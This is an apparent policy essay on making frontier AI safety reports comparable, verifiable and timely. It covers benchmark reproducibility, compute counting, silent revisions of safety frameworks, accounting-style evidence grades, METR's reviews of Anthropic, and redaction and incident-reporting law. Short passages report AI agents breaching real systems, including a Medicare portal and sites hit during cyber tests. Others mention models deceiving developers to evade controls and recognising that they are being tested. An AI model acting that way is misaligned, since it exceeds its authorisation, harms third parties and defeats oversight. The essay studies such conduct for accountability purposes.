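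Each card shows whether the settings needed to rerun the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether results from different sources or set-ups diverge. It has a plain-language view for policymakers and a detailed one for researchers. Software fills in most of the card from existing databases, because evaluators have rarely kept up with forms they must complete by hand.

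Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed for a minimal rerun. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Some developers may have published these settings elsewhere, but a reader who relied on the databases could not have found them.

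For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not depend on the size of the test. If a model answers half of all questions correctly, there is a more than 40% chance that its scores on two random sets of 100 questions will differ by more than five percentage points.

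The cards are a good starting point for safety reports, but they require too little. For ordinary benchmarks, a result passes the rerun check if it includes the temperature and the output limit. Results from tests of AI agents must also include the software around the model, the plan and the limits on the run. A safety report would also have to state whether the safeguards were on, because a score on a weapons test means little without that information.

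### The dispute over counting training compute

Even training compute, the number of computing operations that go into a model, can vary with the counting method. Laws use it to decide which developers have extra duties. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want developers to count all the compute used to develop a model, including abandoned training runs and any "teacher" model whose outputs they use for training. They say the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches.

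Suppose a rule applies above 10²⁶ operations. A developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ for the final training run, 3 × 10²⁵ for a teacher model and 1 × 10²⁵ for abandoned runs. The final run alone is below the threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above it.

The same problem affects costs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. V3 was trained partly using another DeepSeek model, R1, whose development cost the company did not report. The figure can be accurate for what it covers, but comparing it with a competitor's total spending is misleading.

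Casper and colleagues would exempt some items from the count, such as free, openly available models from other developers and work done only to reduce risks to society. They accept reasonable estimates, but would require an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption. Itemising makes comparison easier even if the two sides never agree on a definition, because readers who prefer the narrower count can leave out the extra lines. A safety report can likewise break down test results so that readers can work out the figure they need.

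### Different companies at one time

Comparing written commitments is harder because they have no natural unit of measurement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all for consistency.

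Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

Stelling and colleagues' scores are useful evidence about which written commitments exist at one time, and readers can check the published reasoning for all 780. Small differences in rank are much less informative. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard with broader criteria, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues score only what a safety framework commits a company to, and they give more credit for firm wording than for "may" or "as appropriate". A company could score well for clearly defining a threshold that was far too high, or for making a promise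 it later broke.

Applying the same criteria to every company can also hide differences between them. Having no plan for what to do if control of a model is lost is more worrying at a company with one of the world's most capable models than at a company well behind it, but both lose the same marks.

Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. A reader who quotes the score today may be describing promises that Anthropic no longer makes.

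### One company over time

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of this kind of change companies tell readers about. He collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. He then traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven companies. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences.

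xAI had published no account of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and Zhu asked what a reader would learn about each one from the company's account alone:

| What the company's account told the reader | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Which commitment or type of commitment was involved, but not how it changed | 134 | 34% |
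| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The main finding, that 64% of material changes were "silent", combines the last two rows. On a more lenient reading, the figure is 30%. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict figure fell to 49% and the lenient one to 20%.

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. If the 173 new commitments are included, weakenings make up about 48% of material changes, so the study does not show that safety frameworks are getting weaker overall. It does suggest that companies are less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. In the eight revisions with an account, 70% of weakenings were silent on the strict reading, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

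Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for models "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version dropped the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

The coding is the study's main weakness. No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The first pass and the reliability checks used Claude models, which are made by one of the companies in the study. Two of those models' codes often differed from the final codes on whether an account announced a change fully or only partly, and agreement on that question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The strict figure depends on that distinction, so it is best read as "roughly half to two-thirds". The finding that companies leave many changes unexplained is better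 supported.

Zhu's rate is not a sound basis for ranking companies on safety, because a company could announce every change while weakening all its commitments, or say nothing about a change that improved them. The rate helps readers judge whether they can follow one company over time by reading its own explanations. At present they mostly can't, so they have to compare the documents themselves. That is difficult when a company replaces a file with a changed text at the same address or under the same version label, as Zhu found in nine cases.

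California's SB 53 requires a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU Code asks for a changelog explaining how and why the safety framework changed. A general explanation can satisfy both. Zhu proposes that companies also list every material change and its direction. Anthropic has published marked-up texts for five of the seven revisions to its framework, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0, which contained 86 material changes. A marked-up text shows every edit but does not separate important changes from trivial ones, so a list is still useful.

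### When a test or threshold changes

Accountants also change their methods, and they have rules for keeping reports comparable when they do. The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8) lets a company change an accounting policy only if a standard requires it or if the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. A company that changes voluntarily must explain what it changed and why the new method is better, restate the earlier figures in its report as if it had always used that method, and disclose the size of the adjustment. If it cannot restate those figures after every reasonable effort, it must explain why and apply the new method from the earliest date it can.

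A third remedy is to show old and new figures side by side. Under the IFRS Foundation's *Appendix C Effective date and transition* (2024), companies that adopt IFRS 18, a new standard on presenting accounts, must reconcile each line of the previous year's profit or loss with the figure they originally published. They do this for one year only, which keeps the cost down.

Suppose a developer replaces a hacking test because most models now get nearly full marks. Last year's model scored 82% on the old test, and this year's model scores 55% on the new one. A reader who saw only those two figures might think that the danger had fallen. The developer therefore runs the new test on last year's model and the old test on this year's:

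| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 82% | 31% (restated) |
| This year's model | 94% | 55% |

Both tests now show an increase. If the developer can no longer run last year's model, it can still give this year's model both tests, which at least shows that the new test is much harder. If it can retest the old model, it should keep the tools and budget the same or say what changed. Otherwise better tools could raise the restated score and make the new test look easier than it is.

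Some results are too expensive to restate, such as those from a trial in which dozens of people spend two days planning with a model. In such cases, the developer may only be able to explain the break in the series and start a new one.

Sustainability reporting, where companies publish figures such as their carbon emissions, has a rule on estimates that may suit safety reports. It is stricter than the rule in financial accounts, where a company that revises an estimate normally changes only current and future figures. The IFRS Foundation's *Revision of preceding period estimated amounts* (2024) explains that a company reporting on sustainability must revise last year's estimated metric if new information shows what conditions were like then, and must publish the revised figure, the difference and the reason. Most investors and other users who commented supported the idea, while many companies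 and auditors worried about cost and complexity. The rule does not apply where revision is impracticable or would require hindsight about a forecast. A developer that discovers last year's model had recognised that it was being tested could follow the same rule by correcting the old score but leaving its old forecast of this year's risk unchanged.

A change to a risk threshold is easier to handle because the developer already has the scores. Suppose a developer's safety framework required stronger safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on the new test, and the developer then raised the limit to 70%. This year's model, which scored 55%, would have needed the stronger safeguards under the old limit but does not under the new one. The developer should report both outcomes. If a threshold is written in words rather than numbers, as Google DeepMind's was, the developer can apply the old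 and new wording to its latest model and report whether the result differs.

When a company changes a risk threshold, restating last year's results under the new one, as in financial accounting, helps readers follow the risk. But a threshold also commits the company to take certain steps if results exceed it. If the company exceeded the old threshold last year without taking the steps it had promised, the restatement should not excuse that failure.

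### The case against standardising early

Standardising safety tests now may lock in bad ones. AI models change quickly, and Casper and colleagues suggest that even rules for counting compute may need review every three to six months. Developers would also have a reason to train their models to do well on the official test and to spend less on finding unfamiliar dangers.

Using different tests also has value. Suppose all models share a dangerous ability, and any given test has a 60% chance of detecting it. If five developers use five independent tests, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If they all use the same test, the chance remains 60%.

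Stelling and colleagues offer some support for caution about common rules on risk analysis. They find that a company that adopted the best existing commitments would score only 39% in that area, compared with 75% on governance, and they suggest that some of the methods needed to analyse AI risk may not exist yet. Common rules on boards, risk officers and internal audits seem much less premature, because these have a long history in other industries.

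The objection is convincing against a fixed list of tests, but much less so against common rules for describing them. A developer can invent a new test and still report the number of tries, the model version and whether the safeguards were on. Reporting these details would also make poor tests easier to find, since outsiders could see why two results disagree. A standard setter could later add a few shared tests, each with an expiry date, and leave developers free to run others. Until then, readers will interpret results better than they can now, but often won't be able to tell which developer's model is more dangerous.

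### Possible wording

The following clause is an illustration only and has no legal force.

A developer reports in a way that lets readers see real similarities and differences between models, companies and periods, without making unlike systems look alike to fit a common format. With each important test result, it states the model version, safeguards, tools, prompts, time or token budget, number of tries and scoring rule. If it counts a success in any of several tries, it also gives the success rate on a single try. It keeps its methods the same between reports unless a change would give readers more relevant information that still represents the risk faithfully. When it replaces a test, it explains why, restates earlier results where practicable, and gives old and new results side by side for at least one model. When it revises its safety framework, it lists every material change and says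 whether each one strengthens or weakens a commitment. If it changes a threshold, it reports how its current models compare with both the old and the new one. It keeps every earlier version of the framework public, numbered and dated, so that readers can judge its past conduct by the commitments in force at the time.

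## Making claims verifiable when the evidence is confidential

Readers can usefully compare two results only if they trust both. Developers keep much of the evidence behind their safety reports confidential, so most readers can't check it and must rely on someone who can.

### Direct and indirect verification

Accountants can verify a figure directly, such as by counting the cash in a till, or indirectly, by checking the inputs to a calculation and repeating it. To verify the value of goods in a warehouse, an auditor might check the quantity and unit cost, then recalculate the total.

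An outside assessor can check some safety claims directly. If a developer states that classifiers block dangerous biology requests on all its platforms, the assessor can log in to each one, send a few such requests and see whether they are blocked. Doing this on the contractor platforms would probably have exposed the gap that Anthropic missed in its February 2026 report.

As an example of an indirect check, suppose a developer reports that 20 of 1,000 attacks on a safeguard succeeded. The assessor obtains all 1,000 records, regrades a random sample and recalculates the rate. If the developer graded 5% of the attacks wrongly, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. But the assessor won't find attacks that the developer left out of the records, and repeating a calculation can't show that the method was good. For instance, checking the arithmetic of Anthropic's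 16-person survey would not have fixed the flaw in its answer scale.

Nobody can verify a forecast until the date it covers, but readers still need forecasts, so the accounting boards do not treat verifiability as essential. Under the FASB's framework, a company that publishes a forecast should normally disclose its assumptions, its method and whatever else supports the figure, so that readers can decide whether to use it.

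Suppose a developer's best model scores 60 on a scale of dangerous capability, and the developer forecasts that no model will reach the developer's limit of 80 for ten months. If it discloses that it assumed a rise of two points a month, a reader who expects four can calculate that the limit is five months away. Without knowing the assumption, she can only accept or reject the forecast.

### The fair value hierarchy

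Accountants also grade valuations by how easily outsiders could check them. American and international standards sort fair values into three levels, according to the inputs the company used:

- Level 1 inputs are quoted prices in an active market for an identical item, such as a share on a stock exchange.
- Level 2 inputs are other facts that outsiders can observe, such as the price of a similar bond or a market interest rate.
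- Level 3 inputs are ones that outsiders cannot observe, such as a company's own forecast of a start-up's sales.

A valuation often mixes inputs from several levels. The company must then classify the whole figure by the least observable input that significantly affects the result. If nine inputs come from the market and the tenth is a guess that significantly affects the result, the valuation is Level 3.

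Level 3 figures count in full on the balance sheet, but the company must disclose more about them, including its valuation technique, the important unobservable inputs and how the value would change if those inputs changed. Suppose the company values a private business at ten times that business's annual profit of 5 million, or 50 million. At eight times profit the value would be 40 million, and at twelve times it would be 60 million. The disclosure shows readers how much the value depends on the multiple, though not which multiple is right.

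A figure with a low grade can still be accurate. A careful Level 3 estimate, for example, may be closer to the truth than a price quoted during a market panic.

### An illustrative grading for safety claims

A framework could grade safety claims in much the same way. The letters below are an illustration, and no standard setter uses them.

| Grade | Who can check the claim | Example | Nearest fair value level |
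|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any competent outsider can repeat the test | Refusal rate on published questions, for a model that anyone can use | Level 1 |
| B | An outside assessor has examined the evidence and reports on it | Attacks on a safeguard whose details would help criminals | Level 2 |
| C | Only the developer has seen the evidence | Internal records of attempted misuse | Level 3 |

The middle row is the weakest match, because anyone can look up a Level 2 input, while grade B evidence may be available to only one assessor.

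The rule about mixed inputs also works well for AI safety claims. Suppose a developer concludes that its model poses little risk of biological misuse, based on a public refusal test (grade A), an outside assessor's attacks on the safeguards (grade B) and the developer's own records showing little attempted misuse (grade C). If the conclusion would fail without those records, it is grade C. The developer could still make a narrower claim at grade B, such as that the safeguards withstood the assessor's attacks.

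Grade C claims also need the kind of disclosure that accountants require at Level 3. Suppose a developer's monitor caught four cases of misuse in a month, and the developer believes that it catches 80% of cases. The estimated total is five. If the monitor catches only 40%, the total is ten, and if it catches 10%, the total is 40. A developer that publishes only "about five" leaves out the assumed detection rate, which is the assumption that matters most to the estimate.

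Some important claims will probably remain at grade C. For example, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic once attributed a jump in its models' capabilities to human research rather than help from AI. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly.

AI safety reporting should not copy the accounting rule that companies must use a Level 1 price where one exists. That rule makes sense in accounting because a market price for the identical item is usually the best evidence of its value. A test that anyone can repeat has no such advantage, since it may be old and easy, and developers may have trained their models on the questions. A confidential test run by an outside assessor can be much more relevant, so a developer should not drop it to earn an A.

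### AI Assurance Levels

Two grade B claims can differ greatly in how thoroughly they were checked, because one assessor may have spent an afternoon reading a summary and another three months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on trust and examine the company as a whole, including its internal processes. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as current best practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

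All four AALs would fall within grade B. The letter would show that an outsider had checked a claim, and the AAL would show how thoroughly. The letter is still useful because a company can commission a deep audit of its security and, in the same report, make claims about biology that the auditors never examined.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat the finding as lapsed when they no longer hold. A grade therefore needs a date and a model version. If an assessor tested a safeguard in June and the developer rewrote it in August, a claim about the new version is grade C until someone tests that version.

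### A proposal to match claims to evidence

Accountants accept an unverifiable figure if the company explains it. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues propose a stricter standard for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The idea could also apply to company reports.

It covers claims that a model is safe enough, below a threshold or adequately protected. A bare benchmark score is outside its scope unless the paper uses the score to support such a conclusion. For each claim, the paper's authors would list what evidence a reader needs, which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and how uncertain the result is. They would then choose one of three tiers:

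- **Public**, the default. They release the test questions, code and scoring rules, and the claim has ordinary scientific standing.
- **Controlled**, where publication would create a material risk. A confidential panel or approved auditor examines the evidence, the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy, and the claim has strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted**, where even confidential review is impossible. The claim can appear as background but cannot justify a release or show that a model is below a threshold.

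In an invented example, a developer reports no rise in incidents over 90 days of monitoring. Outsiders cannot examine the monitoring data, so the paper may mention the result but may not use it to argue that the model was fit for release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. The first is that publishing dangerous test material would cause harm. The lower two tiers largely address this. Another is that laboratory test results may not hold in real use. They agree, but say that stating the test conditions clearly at least lets readers trace the difference.

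Two more objections are that companies do not need a conference's approval and that they might stop submitting papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but a company can put the same claim in a system card, where no reviewer can require the company to narrow it. The objections are weaker for a legally required report, because the developer cannot choose to publish its claims elsewhere instead.

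The last objection is that companies might capture the confidential panel, or that it might leak. The proposal would limit the panel to staff of national AI safety institutes and academics without ties to the companies. Members would serve fixed terms, and their access would be logged. Leaks are a practical worry for any outside reviewer. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at the evaluator in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

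An outright ban on restricted claims may go too far for company reports. Regulators and the public would want to know when a developer thinks an internal model is dangerous, even if nobody else has seen the evidence. The rule makes more sense for reassuring claims. A developer could report any concern at grade C but would need grade A or B evidence before stating that a risk is below its limit.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic could block

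METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best-documented attempt at grade B. For the first, a pilot published as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report and other material, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out. The reviewers worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

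A veto can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose an assessor reviews ten reports and finds five weak. If the companies block four of the five critical reviews, readers see six reviews, five of them favourable, and may conclude that weak reports are rare. Letting the assessor disclose that a company blocked a review would remove most of this effect.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report using a copy that included five passages not in the public version. METR also used its own evidence, including measurements of how long a task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete and early results from unreleased tests. This made the review less dependent on what Anthropic chose to share.

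METR noted in its updated review of the February 2026 Risk Report that the section on automated research had no marked redactions but relied heavily on evidence that was not public. A reader who looked only for blacked-out text would have thought nothing was missing. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the evidence.

METR's terms changed in the autumn. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to examine the material and publish their evidence and reasoning. METR's next three publications on Anthropic fell on either side of the change:

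| Publication | What METR used | What Anthropic could do | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of the August Risk Report, 20 October | Only the internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part | None |
| Review of the automated research section, 5 November | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | METR described all the important ones |
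| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the October review, which they began under the older terms, "relatively lightweight". They had only the report, so they could judge whether its argument followed from the evidence but had little means of checking whether the evidence was true. They made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

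For the November publications, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted text. This right matters to readers even without a veto. When METR reviewed the automated research section, it could openly disagree with Anthropic about whether the company's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, and readers could tell that no hidden redaction had changed the result.

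### The assessment of research acceleration

The most ambitious of the three publications, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

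METR had deep but mostly indirect access. Brinsa notes that the team relied on documents and conversations with staff, and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. METR could recalculate Anthropic's trends, but it used scores supplied by the company.

The findings varied in how much the public could check:

| Question | METR's answer | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast have Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks grown since October 2025? | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 |
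| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks? | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3; some of the evidence is confidential |
| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | Perhaps 80% | A subjective judgement, partly from confidential evidence |

Readers can at least dispute the first row. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An outside statistician could test other sets of models and propose a third explanation.

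For the other two rows, she would soon run out of evidence. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

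### What readers can infer from withheld evidence

METR's conclusion is still informative. A team with unusual access spent eleven weeks on the question and reached a less reassuring answer than Anthropic's public wording in August, "not yet by a factor of 2". If Anthropic had been choosing the conclusions, it would probably have preferred to avoid this contradiction. Readers should not give this point too much weight, because a reputation for rapid progress may also help a company that sells AI.

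How much an assessor's endorsement should raise readers' confidence in a claim depends on how demanding the assessor is. Suppose a reader gives a company's claim a 50% chance of being true. If a demanding assessor endorses 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its endorsement raises that probability to 82%. A lenient assessor that endorses 90% of true claims but 60% of false ones raises it only to 60%. The two endorsements may be worded identically. Readers usually learn how demanding an assessor is by seeing how it handled the evidence, and redactions prevent them from seeing this.

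In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The acceleration assessment does not meet this standard, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's own team was not unanimous. Another group of experts might have reached a different answer from the same material.

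Readers can infer little from a redaction about whether the missing evidence would strengthen or weaken a claim. Anthropic's stated reason would apply equally to a discovery that greatly speeds up research and to a detailed record of something that failed to. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. That is a fair reading of METR's confidence, but readers cannot confirm that the full case is stronger. They can reasonably believe that METR found the hidden evidence persuasive and still treat the public figures as support for a wider range than "about twice".

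Such qualifications are easily lost. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary left out "likely" and the restriction to well-specified tasks, and replaced METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 with "a year ago". People summarising a report would be more likely to keep a short grade attached to its headline conclusion than a paragraph on redactions.

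Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor with such ties, Gyges argues, might have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

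The complaint about staff may become less serious, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. METR's unwelcome findings are evidence that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic in this case, but Anthropic could have declined individual requests for information and can end the arrangement. A legal right of access would address this problem better than any promise from Anthropic.

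More people could also look at the evidence in confidence. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment in November 2026. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted the case against publication but argued that it did not rule out a confidential copy for Parliament, and asked for one by 11 December.

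Byrne's argument seems right in principle, because commercial secrecy is a reason to keep evidence from competitors, and a legislature is not a competitor. Anthropic could reasonably ask how the committee would keep the document secure and who would help its members interpret it. If a second group of experts read the full text for the committee and agreed with METR, the public would have more reason to trust the conclusion, even without seeing more of the evidence.

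### Redactions under the law

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact a document it must publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and its justification, as far as those same concerns allow. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's and Illinois's laws follow the same template, and Illinois also allows redactions in the published audit report.

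Under the European Code of Practice, a developer that publishes a summary of its Model Report may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The California rule is useful but leaves two gaps. A developer could write that it had removed two paragraphs on training methods to protect trade secrets, and readers would not know whether its conclusion of low risk depended on them. METR's statements about redactions address this gap. The rule also applies only to what a developer removes from a document, so it does not cover evidence that the developer relied on but never wrote into the report, as in February.

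The rule also doesn't cover METR's own assessments, because the law doesn't require developers to publish them. What readers learn about redactions in those assessments depends on METR's contract with the company.

### Possible wording

Nobody has adopted the wording below, which only illustrates what a clause on verifiability could contain.

A developer states its safety claims precisely enough for an independent expert to check them. It grades each important claim by whether outsiders can repeat the test, an outside assessor has examined the evidence, or only the developer has seen it. A conclusion gets the grade of the weakest evidence it significantly depends on. The developer does not use evidence that only it has seen to claim that a risk is below its limit. For forecasts and other claims that outsiders cannot verify, it discloses its assumptions and methods and shows how the result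 would change under other reasonable assumptions. When it cites an outside assessment, it gives the date, the model versions covered, what the assessor saw, and what the assessor requested but did not receive. It also discloses any financial or close personal ties between the assessor and the developer, and any right the developer has to block or edit the findings. The assessor may always disclose that the developer used such a right, and whether a conclusion depends on withheld evidence. The developer marks each redaction, explains it, and states whether a conclusion depends on the missing material. It does the same for important evidence left out of the report entirely, and gives the responsible public authority confidential access to the full evidence.

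## Publishing in time and in a form readers can understand

Even a well-checked report is of little use if it arrives after readers have had to act, or if they cannot find the parts that matter.

### Decisions that a release-day report misses

A report is timely if it arrives before the decision it could inform, so the same publication date can be early for one reader and late for another. At least five dates matter for a model:

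| Date | Decision that depends on information at the time | If the developer reports only at release |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | Whether a regulator should question the company's monitoring and access controls | Too late for the first weeks or months of use |
| Release | Whether a business should build on the model | In time, unless the business had early access |
| Major update | Whether customers should keep using the model | The report describes the old version |
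| Discovery of an error in a report | Whether people who relied on the report should think again | The error stands |
| Incident | Whether the people affected need to protect themselves, and whether to investigate | The report came out too early to cover it |

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it announced the model. By then, the company had been using the model internally for six weeks. A regulator who thought the company's internal monitoring was too weak could still have asked for changes, but too late to affect those six weeks.

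Publishing on release day isn't ideal for decisions about the release either. A hospital can spend a week reading the system card before it adopts a model. But if the model is good at breaking into banking software, bank customers don't get that week, because attackers may get access to the model the day the system card is published.

### Legal deadlines

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a transparency report before or at deployment. The other regimes set similar deadlines for model reports but different ones for incident reports. The Illinois incident deadlines below come from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, and the European ones come from a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk.

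| Law or code | Report on a new model | Notice of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California | Before or at deployment | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | With each new model | 72 hours |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Before deployment | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice | Before release | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

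New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15-day deadline, but the two may start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. According to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred.

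Suppose a developer sees the first signs of trouble on 1 March and concludes on 20 March that they meet the legal definition. California's deadline is 16 March if the first signs count as discovery, while New York's is 23 March. A company that investigates slowly would have more time to report under New York's wording.

The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt therefore has no duty to report it under this rule, even though others could still prepare for misuse of the stolen model. However, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if no one is hurt, when the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

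Most readers will never see these notices, because the section of California law reproduced by CounselStack exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must instead send the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymised, combined information. If the office reviews an incident just after one report, the incident will not appear until the next, about a year later, and that report may not identify the company involved.

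### Incidents that come to light months later

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

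The deadlines in the American state laws might not have helped. A breach with minor effects and no injuries would probably fall outside California's definition unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Even if it qualified, the ordinary notice would go to an office in California rather than the Australian government. Under a framework for safety reports, developers should therefore notify the people and organisations affected as well as their own regulator.

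A deadline that runs from discovery also doesn't limit how long discovery takes. In a letter to Anthropic about its models' attacks on real systems during cybersecurity tests, Rep. Casar's office (2026) noted that the earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic could have met a 72-hour deadline from discovery, and for the owner of the affected website the report would still have come roughly three months late.

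Each account of an incident should therefore say when the incident began, when the developer found it, when the developer told those affected, and when the public heard about it. Readers could then see whether any delay came from weak monitoring or from a decision to wait.

### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model.

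California's law, in force since January 2026, leaves less room for the first explanation. A model counts as deployed once a third party can use it, whatever the developer calls the release, unless the main purpose of the release is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might try to claim this exception for an experimental release. The second explanation now depends on whether the model's training compute, including later fine-tuning, exceeds the law's threshold.

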